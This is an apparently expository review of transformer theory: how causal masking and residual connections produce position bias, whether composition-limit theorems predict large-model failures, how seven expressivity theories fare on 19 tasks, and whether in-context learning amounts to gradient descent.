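### What the causal mask does in one layer and in many

A language model's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the effect of the mask alone by assuming that every head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens the mask allows. After one layer, the vector at the last token is a plain average of the whole input, so every position influences it equally. Someone who analyzed only one layer would conclude that the mask favors no position.

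A second layer changes this. In an input of four tokens, the last token now averages four vectors that are themselves averages. The first token contributed to all four, and the last to only one. Their shares of the result, from first token to last, are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06.

For a long input, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the length, so that x is near 0 at the start and 1 at the end. After one layer, the vector at position z gives each token before it a share proportional to 1/z. The second layer adds up these shares for all z between x and 1, and the integral of 1/z over that range is ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats the integration, so the influence after H layers is

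ρ_H(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The values below are relative to an equal share for every token, which would be 1.

| Layers | Influence at x = 0.01 | Influence at x = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 0.24 | 44 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 0.056 | 293 |
| 6 | 17.3 | 0.0013 | about 13,000 |

After 24 layers, the first token of a 2,048-token input would have 99.99 per cent of the influence. The one-layer calculation is correct, but adding more layers reverses its conclusion.

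*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proved a similar result without assuming uniform attention. If the query, key and accumulated value matrices stay bounded, the first token's share of the influence approaches one as layers are added. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes some influence back towards the start, and the mask prevents any from moving towards later tokens.

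They also show that depth counteracts a built-in distance penalty. In a single layer with a penalty of m per token, nearby tokens have more influence. After t further layers, the most influential token is roughly t / (e^m − 1) positions back. With m = 0.1 and 24 layers in all (t = 23), that is about 219 tokens.

This theory explains a preference for the start, but it can't account for the preference for the end that Liu and colleagues had found. Deep trained models don't collapse onto their first token either, and Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy as an open problem.

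### Residual connections restore the preference for the end

Their theorem leaves out the residual stream, which lets information at the last token reach the output without passing through attention at all. Suppose attention supplies a fraction α of each layer's result and the vector already in the stream supplies the rest. Chowdhury shows that the influence becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σᵣ C(H,r) α^r (1−α)^(H−r) ρᵣ(x)

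with r running from 1 to H. The term with δ is a spike at the last token, from the path that skips attention in every layer. The sum covers the paths that go through attention in r of the H layers, C(H,r) being the number of ways to choose those layers.

With two layers and α = 0.5, a quarter of the influence stays on the last token. The remainder follows the curve 0.5 + 0.25 ln(1/x), which is 1.65 at x = 0.01 and 0.67 at x = 0.5. Both ends now outweigh the middle. But the result depends on α. In a model with 24 layers, the direct path would leave 29 per cent of the influence on the last token if α were 0.05, but less than a ten-millionth if α were 0.5.

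In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measure this mix in each layer of trained models instead of assuming it. The first version appeared in February, a month before Chowdhury's paper. They compare the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence, which is how much a small change to a token's input vector alters the probability of the model's predicted next token. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 with the measured mix.

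The fit is most impressive for the ALiBi models, for which Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention logits and kept only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured mix. The error was still only 0.02 for MPT-30B and 0.03 for a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. RoPE models don't allow this separation, so the prediction for them uses attention patterns averaged from the trained model, and part of the predicted effect may come from training. Herasimchyk and colleagues also found some causal evidence. When they made the attention output stronger or weaker in six models, the influence of the start and the end moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. The main results are for inputs of 256 tokens, much shorter than the ones on which people notice the problem.

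To rule out training as the cause, Chowdhury measured each position's influence in a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B network with random weights. Influence already formed a U over 2,048 tokens. The formula ranked the positions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though this doesn't test how deep the dip is. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as Barbero and colleagues' result on Gaussian vectors would suggest.

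After ordinary pretraining, the same architecture still had a U-shaped curve, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that training fails to overcome the curve's initial shape. But the tenfold increase also means that training changed the curve a great deal, and training might have produced a U even from a flat start.

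Neither paper shows that the influence curve causes wrong answers. The gradient measures how much the output would shift if a token's vector changed slightly, averaged over many texts. A retrieval head can still pick out a particular fact from a region whose average influence is low. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the gradient measures accuracy, despite calling the phenomenon "a structural inevitability" of deep models. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, are more cautious even about influence. They find that the mask can give more influence to the start and the residual stream can preserve a bias towards the end, but neither alone is enough to force a U-shaped curve.

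### What the training data reward

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U-shaped curve is an adaptation to the demands of a model's training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using tasks from research on human memory. One set of models learned free recall, which meant reproducing the whole list in any order. A second set learned running span, which meant reproducing only the last one to seven items. A third set learned both tasks.

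The free-recall models recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first items. The running-span models did best on the items closest to the end. Training on both tasks made the two GPT-2 models' accuracy on the full list U-shaped. The Llama model's accuracy stayed almost flat, but it now started recalling from either end of the list.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong architectural account. The same network produced different accuracy curves depending on its task, and the largest one had hardly any dip. But the data can't fully explain the results either, because free recall rewards every position equally and the models still favoured the start. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this bias to processing the list in order. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, showed the same bias, while T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, did not.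 Disabling layers with attention sinks, where heads put most of their weight on the first token, removed the bias.

The two accounts can therefore be combined. The architecture would tilt the model towards the start, and the demand for recent items would add the other arm of the U. The recurrent network complicates this a little, because it has no stack of masked attention layers and so can't have acquired its preference through the repeated averaging in Chowdhury's derivation. The experiment also shows only that a mixture of demands is enough to produce a U, not that ordinary pretraining text contains such a mixture.

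Wu, Wang and colleagues found something similar in small attention-only networks that had to match a query to one of eight items. With RoPE or another positional encoding, accuracy was U-shaped when the training data put the answer at the first or last position, but not when the answer was equally likely to be at any position. With the evenly distributed data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the start, as the paper's theorem predicts.

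Changing the training data can also reduce the problem in a full-sized model. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B further on questions whose answers depended on short segments of long inputs, to teach the model that any position could matter. This largely overcame the loss in the middle. In *LongCrafter* (2026), two open models trained on synthetic questions almost always found the evidence at all five tested positions among 20 documents. When the same base models were trained on other long-input datasets, their accuracy fell the later the evidence came, in one case to about 40 per cent.

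Such repairs show that an architectural bias doesn't set a limit on accuracy, at least at these lengths. They don't prove that poor data caused the original problem, since extra training could compensate for the bias.

### How large the loss is in recent models

The symmetrical U-shaped curve of 2023 is no longer typical. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with facts near the end of the input and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also describes large models as usually stronger at the end of the input, but includes a case where the start was stronger.

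The size of the effect also depends on how one measures it. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), six model variants answered questions about patients' health records. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5 per cent, for answers located 20 to 30 per cent of the way through a record and lowest, at 37.6 per cent, for those at 70 to 80 per cent. The paper calls this a U, but a U would have its high points at the ends and its low point in the middle. Average accuracy was 43.2 per cent in the middle of the records and 45.2 per cent outside it, a difference of only 2.0 points. Picking the best and worst of ten segments after seeing the results makes the gap look larger.

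In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with similar problems and their worked solutions. They tested nine models from Chinese developers, with 50 problems in each condition. The table gives the percentage answered correctly when the input was about 64,000 tokens long.

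| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 |

MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96 to 8 per cent, but three of the four newest models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) lost almost nothing. When the filler consisted of unanswered problems, however, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the length.

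An influence curve that depends only on position can't explain these differences. When the filler was ordinary prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did 2 points better in the middle than at the end, although it had lost 88 points at the same length and position with different filler. Among the five older models, 76 per cent of errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 per cent at the end, so the models had probably solved or copied the wrong problem in many cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the failure better than sensitivity to position. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy at 8,000 tokens, but the copy also made it clearer which problem to solve.

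Qwen 2.5-7B is the clearest exception, because it lost 30 points in the middle at 64,000 tokens even when the filler was unrelated prose. Similar problems in the filler therefore can't be the only cause of its failure. With the same unrelated prose, three of the other four older models stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at every length.

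## Do proofs about small transformers predict which tasks large models fail?

The best-known theorem about what small transformers can't do proves that a transformer with one attention layer can't chain two facts together if it has enough facts to choose from. Large models often fail to chain two facts when they have to answer immediately. But they fail with far fewer facts than the theorem requires, and their success depends on how they learned the facts, which the theorem doesn't account for. In a test of seven broader theories of what transformers can compute, the best predicted small networks' performance fairly well, but none predicted large language models' performance as well as always answering "hard" would have.

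### One layer cannot compose two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider prompts that list many people's mothers, then many people's professions, and then ask for the profession of John's mother. The first list describes a function g from people to their mothers, and the second describes a function f from people to their professions, each with n possible inputs. The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John.

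In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to give the answer, f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which value of f Xavier needs and has to describe the whole function. There are nⁿ possible functions, so a full description takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two functions must produce the same message, and Xavier will get some questions wrong.

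An attention layer limits Faye's message. A head's softmax average is a weighted sum of value vectors divided by a sum of exponentials. Both sums split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from the question. Faye's part of the first sum is d numbers, where d is the size of the head's output, and her part of the second is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, her whole message is H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

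H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If R is the difference between the two sides, the error rate over random functions and questions is at least R / (3n log₂ n).

A layer in a model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 heads that each output 128 numbers at 16 bits. Faye's message is then 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and n log₂ n exceeds that when n is about 5,300. The theorem therefore guarantees mistakes from this single layer only if the prompt lists more than 10,000 facts. The guaranteed minimum error rate is 4 per cent at n = 6,000 and 17 per cent at n = 10,000, and it never exceeds a third.

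The proof also covers a much simpler task. Peng and colleagues point out that g hardly matters, because the proof doesn't limit Grace's message. Suppose a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends by asking where Einstein was born. One layer can't reliably produce the answer at the last token, because that token doesn't contain Einstein's name. A second layer removes this difficulty, as it does for induction heads. Large models routinely perform such lookups, so the theorem doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard for them from easy ones.

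### From the theorem to hallucination

Peng and colleagues offer the theorem as a partial explanation of hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that language models produce. Their opening example is a model that gave the wrong birthday for Chopin's father, although the prompt contained both the father's name and the date. They call composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture" and suspect that the weakness also affects models with many layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) interprets the theorem the same way and extends it to one layer of a state-space model, an architecture that stores information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory.

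Peng and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the result applies only when n is larger than the layer's dimensions allow, and that it breaks down for several layers. Their evidence from real models is a handful of wrong answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to puzzles about three or four people. In one puzzle, Alice is Bob's younger sister and Bob is Tim's elder brother. All three models concluded that Alice is younger than Tim, though the puzzle doesn't give enough information to tell.

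The theorem can't explain these mistakes. The puzzles involve a few people, not thousands, and Peng and colleagues let the models reason step by step, which the proof doesn't cover. The puzzle about Alice also isn't a composition of two functions, since the difficulty is noticing that the answer doesn't follow.

The same paper also covers transformers with any fixed number of layers, including deep models. It shows that they can't solve certain tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, for inputs of every size unless two complexity classes, L and NL, are equal, which most researchers doubt. But the failures may begin only beyond some unknown input size.

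### What more layers change

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. Their task is to chain L functions with L layers. The prompt gives the functions in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. Because of the causal mask, the tokens that describe that function can't look ahead to see which of its values the question will need. An L-layer model fails at the task whenever

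Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With the same heads and precision as before, Hdp is 65,536, and n would have to be at least 65,536²⁵⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The true threshold may be far lower, since Chen and colleagues wanted to show how the difficulty grows and not to find the exact point of failure. But no real prompt comes anywhere near the length for which they have proved it.

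Chen and colleagues also show that L + 1 layers can solve the task with few parameters, and so can one layer with L steps of chain of thought. This result is more useful for judging real models, because a model with dozens of layers has plenty of depth for two steps, provided training has arranged those layers suitably. They nevertheless describe their theorem as a theoretical justification for the trouble transformers have with multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles. The theorem could apply to those tasks only if they required about as many sequential steps as the model has layers.

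### How a trained model takes two steps

In these theorems, all the facts are in the prompt. When a model instead chains facts it learned in training, the limit on Faye's message does not apply, because the model can retrieve a fact from its weights without receiving it through attention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

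Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should not have produced California's capital.

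This is strong evidence for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain how the model moves information between tokens, the subject of the one-layer theorem.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied both failures and successes in six open models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what a vector inside the model represented, they patched it into another prompt that leads the model to describe it. At the word "Imagine", early layers often represented John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts. They could read the bridge from this position in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The answer, Yoko Ono, usually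 appeared in later layers, at the last token.

This order suggests why a model might store both facts and still fail. By the time it identifies Lennon, the remaining layers may lack the information about who married whom, even if earlier layers have it. To test this, Biran and colleagues ran the prompt once, saved a vector from a later layer, and put it into an earlier layer on a second run. This back-patching let the model use the earlier layers again, and it corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token patched.

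Those figures are a best case, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The difference in timing is also less regular than the title suggests. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successes and 11.9 in failures, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures. Still, back-patching adds no new facts and doesn't widen any layer, so many of these models must already have contained what they needed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites further work in which higher layers often failed to use a bridge that the model had correctly retrieved.

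The step-by-step account fits longer chains less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reading method to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could read the final answer at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-step questions. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later. Reading an entity from a layer doesn't prove that the model used it, but the reversed order is hard to reconcile with a circuit that always finishes one step before starting the next.

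### Two-step recall in frontier models

Newer models are much better at combining facts without a chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose questions for which guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent. With four steps, every model was at or near chance.

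The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. Instead, Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered its score, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised it.

Filler text also raises the scores of Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini's two-step accuracy rose from 46 to 60 per cent and Opus 4's from 17 to 31. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but the answer still comes after the same number of layers. A shortage of layers therefore can't fully explain the failures that filler corrects.

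In another test, which resembles the theorem's task, Greenblatt put a lookup table for each step into the prompt, so that Claude Opus 4.5 could answer by matching strings. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model answered every two- and three-step problem correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-step problems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such tables are small. For the 118 chemical elements, for example, n log₂ n is about 800 bits, well within the capacity of the single layer calculated earlier.

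Greenblatt also tested Leo Gao's January 2023 hypothesis that language models would keep struggling to compose facts without a chain of thought. The test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right 128 times out of 128. A harder version was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini reached 80 per cent with filler, while Opus 4.5 never got it right.

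### Being able to represent a solution and being able to learn it

The theorems are about expressivity, meaning whether any setting of a network's weights would solve a task. Much of the evidence on chained facts suggests that the failures are instead problems of learnability, meaning whether training finds such a setting.

Models' success on two-step questions varies with the kind of fact involved. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On its measure of how well models combine facts, the best models reached 80 per cent when the bridge (the answer to the first step) was a country but 5 per cent when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two steps, so a limit that depends only on the number of steps can't explain the difference.

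How the facts were presented to the model also matters. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models could combine two facts without a chain of thought if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed completely otherwise. They could answer the same kind of question when allowed to write out the steps, so they had learned the separate facts.

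In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The models learned to answer directly, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. The number of layers they needed grew only linearly, which still makes depth a constraint, as the theory for several layers suggests.

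*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a failure on about the smallest possible problem. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. When the prompt stated the requested year directly and had no background text, every model scored at least 99.1 per cent. The composition theorem gives reason to expect trouble with two steps, but not with only three people.

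### Seven theories against nineteen tasks

All these studies concern one kind of task, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven general theories on 19 tasks and filled in missing predictions with their own proofs. The tasks include deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 (majority), deciding whether the number of 1s is odd (parity), retrieving the item at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a network. The theories classify each task as easy or hard, and Altabaa and colleagues checked these classifications in three experiments.

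In the first experiment, they trained a four-layer transformer separately on each task at lengths from 8 to 256 and tested it on new examples of the same length. In the second, they trained small transformers on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, at lengths up to 128. A task counted as easy if the best model scored at least 90 per cent at the longest length, corrected for guessing where needed. The second experiment also required success at every shorter length.

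The table shows how many outcomes each of the seven theories predicted correctly. The last row gives the score for a baseline that always answers "hard".

| Theory | What it assumes about transformers | Same length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one token, under a causal mask | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | They compute like circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
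| TC⁰ | The circuits also have gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Heads only count earlier tokens, by averaging over them evenly | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions act like computers exchanging limited messages in rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Only a little information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard to learn if changing almost any single bit changes the answer | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) | 2 (of 7) |
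| Always "hard" | Nothing | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP does clearly better than the constant answer on small transformers, with 16 correct predictions against 11 in one comparison and 13 against 10 in the other. On language models, the constant answer is right on 15 of 17 tasks, more than any theory. The only tasks any language model succeeded on at length 128 were checking whether all bits are 1 and whether a network contains a given link.

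The theories' scores on language models therefore mostly reflect how many tasks each theory predicts will be hard. Of the 17 tasks, C-RASP predicts that 12 are hard, star-free 11, AC⁰ and BAPO six each, and TC⁰ and MPC two each. Ranking the theories by these counts gives the same order as ranking them by score. Easier tasks or stronger models might distinguish the theories better. The newest model tested dates from March 2026.

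Altabaa and colleagues find that predictions that a task is hard are generally more reliable than predictions that it is easy. A theorist can show that a task is easy by constructing suitable weights by hand, but training may never find those weights. Under some theories, a task counts as easy only because the theory doesn't rule it out.

C-RASP also predicts failure where transformers succeed. Its heads average evenly, so they can't choose a token by its content, and it predicts that a transformer can't do the lookup that induction heads perform. Small transformers learned this lookup, and some did it at eight times their training length. But when the task required two such lookups in a row, they succeeded only at length 8, and with three they never succeeded. Altabaa and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulty in learning, since transformers can express a solution.

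### Parity and majority

Four theories correctly predicted that small transformers would do badly on parity, but three of them probably for the wrong reason. In star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, parity is hard because the simplified transformers can't represent a solution that works at every length. But there are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a network could in principle memorise all the answers. Trained on 65,536 examples of that length, the four-layer transformers still reached only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent accuracy on examples they had trained on, where guessing would give 50. A limit on generalising to longer strings can't explain this failure to fit the training data.

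The sensitivity theory gives a more plausible reason. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and the weights that compute functions of this kind lie in narrow, isolated regions of weight space that training is unlikely to find.

Small transformers' trouble checking whether a network contains a given link is another failure of learning. They failed when trained only on the final answer, but mostly succeeded when Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list of links and labelled each link as matching or not. Both changes may have helped, since putting the question first lets a model with a causal mask compare each link with the question as it processes the list.

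Majority shows the opposite pattern. Small transformers learned it at every length up to 256 bits, including some trained only on strings of up to 32 bits. The language models managed it at some short lengths but failed at 128. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO predict this failure on the ground that transformers can't combine information from the whole input, but the small transformers did. The cause must therefore be some difference between a language model and a small transformer trained on one task. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenization, the training data, the training procedure and the need to learn many tasks at once as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't separate them.

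With chain of thought at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at lengths up to 128, including parity and majority. This doesn't refute the seven theories, which describe a single pass through the network, but their predictions of "hard" are little guide to what a model can do when it writes out its steps. GPT-5 still failed on bracket matching, binary addition and one retrieval task. The bracket failures probably come from the required answer format, a list of every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string. In binary addition, 3 to 25 per cent of the responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens before finishing, but excluding them would not have changed the grade.

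## Do models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent?

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as news stories labelled by topic, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the model runs gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a neural network, on the examples in the prompt. This is exactly right for a single simplified attention layer trained on linear regression. Deeper trained models depart from gradient descent, and there is little evidence that pretrained language models use it. The single-layer derivation also can't explain why a model's answers change when the same examples appear in a different order.

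### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input x with its label y, and asks for the label of 3. Linear regression looks for a weight w that makes wx close to y. The squared error over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is

(1/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size η, from w. If w starts at zero, one step gives

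w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

With η = 0.4, w is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. For any query input q, the prediction is

wq = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢq)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. Let each example be one token that contains both x and y, with x as its key and y as its value. The query token contains 3, with a zero in place of the label. The products of the query with the two keys are 3 and 6. Linear attention leaves out softmax and uses these products as weights, so the layer computes 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. An output matrix then multiplies this total by η/N = 0.2, which again gives 6. The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order, so they agree for any examples and any query. When each input is a list of numbers, xᵢq becomes a dot product.

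This equality does not hold with softmax, which would turn 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted average of the labels would then be 3.9.

The correct answer of 6 also depends on the step size, which happens to suit these inputs. The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but the same layer would set w to 8 and predict 24. Because w starts at zero, gradient descent has no errors of its own to correct until the second step. The first step only adds up the labels, weighted by how well each input matches the query, so it is as much a similarity vote as a learning algorithm.

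### What small trained models learn

This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which also tested whether training would find it. The researchers trained one linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step at the best step size. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged, so the layer had probably learned the same algorithm, not just how to produce the same answers. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's predictions got worse along with those of gradient descent, as the prediction of 24 would suggest.

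Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved why training leads one linear layer to take a gradient step. They drew the inputs and the true weights from standard normal distributions and added noise to the labels. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which one linear layer can't do. The closest the layer can get, averaged over tasks, is one gradient step from zero, so the step is optimal only among predictors the layer can compute. The same holds when the labels come from a random neural network and no straight line fits them.

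When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper models, made of stacked linear layers, these generally beat the same number of ordinary gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), trained transformers matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found that a small transformer reached the least-squares answer mainly through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, and not through gradient steps.

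Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether trained models follow any textbook method. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on examples with 20 input numbers that varied in only 10 of the 20 possible directions. The model did well on new inputs from those directions and badly on inputs from the other ten, where least squares works just as well. Even on familiar inputs, the model's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once the prompt contained enough examples to determine the answer. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, also found that transformers' squared error levelled off at 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude higher than that of gradient descent.

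These results rule out the textbook algorithms, but not a learned variant of them. Mahankali and colleagues show that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, even the optimal single layer rescales its gradient step to suit the training data. The layer doesn't learn how to handle a direction that is missing from that data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that performance collapses when the test data have larger labels or a wider range of inputs than the training data. But *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer pretrained on a varied mixture of regression tasks can stay accurate under some distribution shifts.

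Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", and they describe the results as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. But their formal hypothesis covers transformers trained on autoregressive tasks in general, which would include language models. One early critic wrote in the Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* that the abstract had led them to expect an explanation of how GPT models learn from examples.

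### Derivations for softmax attention

Newer derivations put softmax back. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, study classification with one attention layer. In their version, the similarity between an example and the query is

exp(−‖xᵢ − q‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If all inputs have length one, this is proportional to exp(xᵢ·q / σ²), which has the form of a softmax numerator. The softmax denominator then acts as a step size that varies with the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie close to the query. Trained one-layer models behaved much like this construction. But it is still one step from zero, so calling it gradient descent adds little to calling it a similarity vote.

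The construction in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) takes several gradient steps, with each softmax layer updating a set of regression weights stored in the residual stream, using the gradient divided by the current loss. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives a similar construction for temporal-difference learning, a method of estimating future rewards, and proves that transformer weights that implement it are among those that minimise a training loss. Transformers with softmax attention can therefore implement such algorithms, but neither result shows that a language model trained on ordinary text uses them.

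Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive an equivalence that holds for almost any attention layer followed by an MLP. Let a be the attention output without the examples, a + δ the output with them, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. Removing the examples and adding

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W leaves the block's output unchanged, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of such weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues rewrite as gradient steps.

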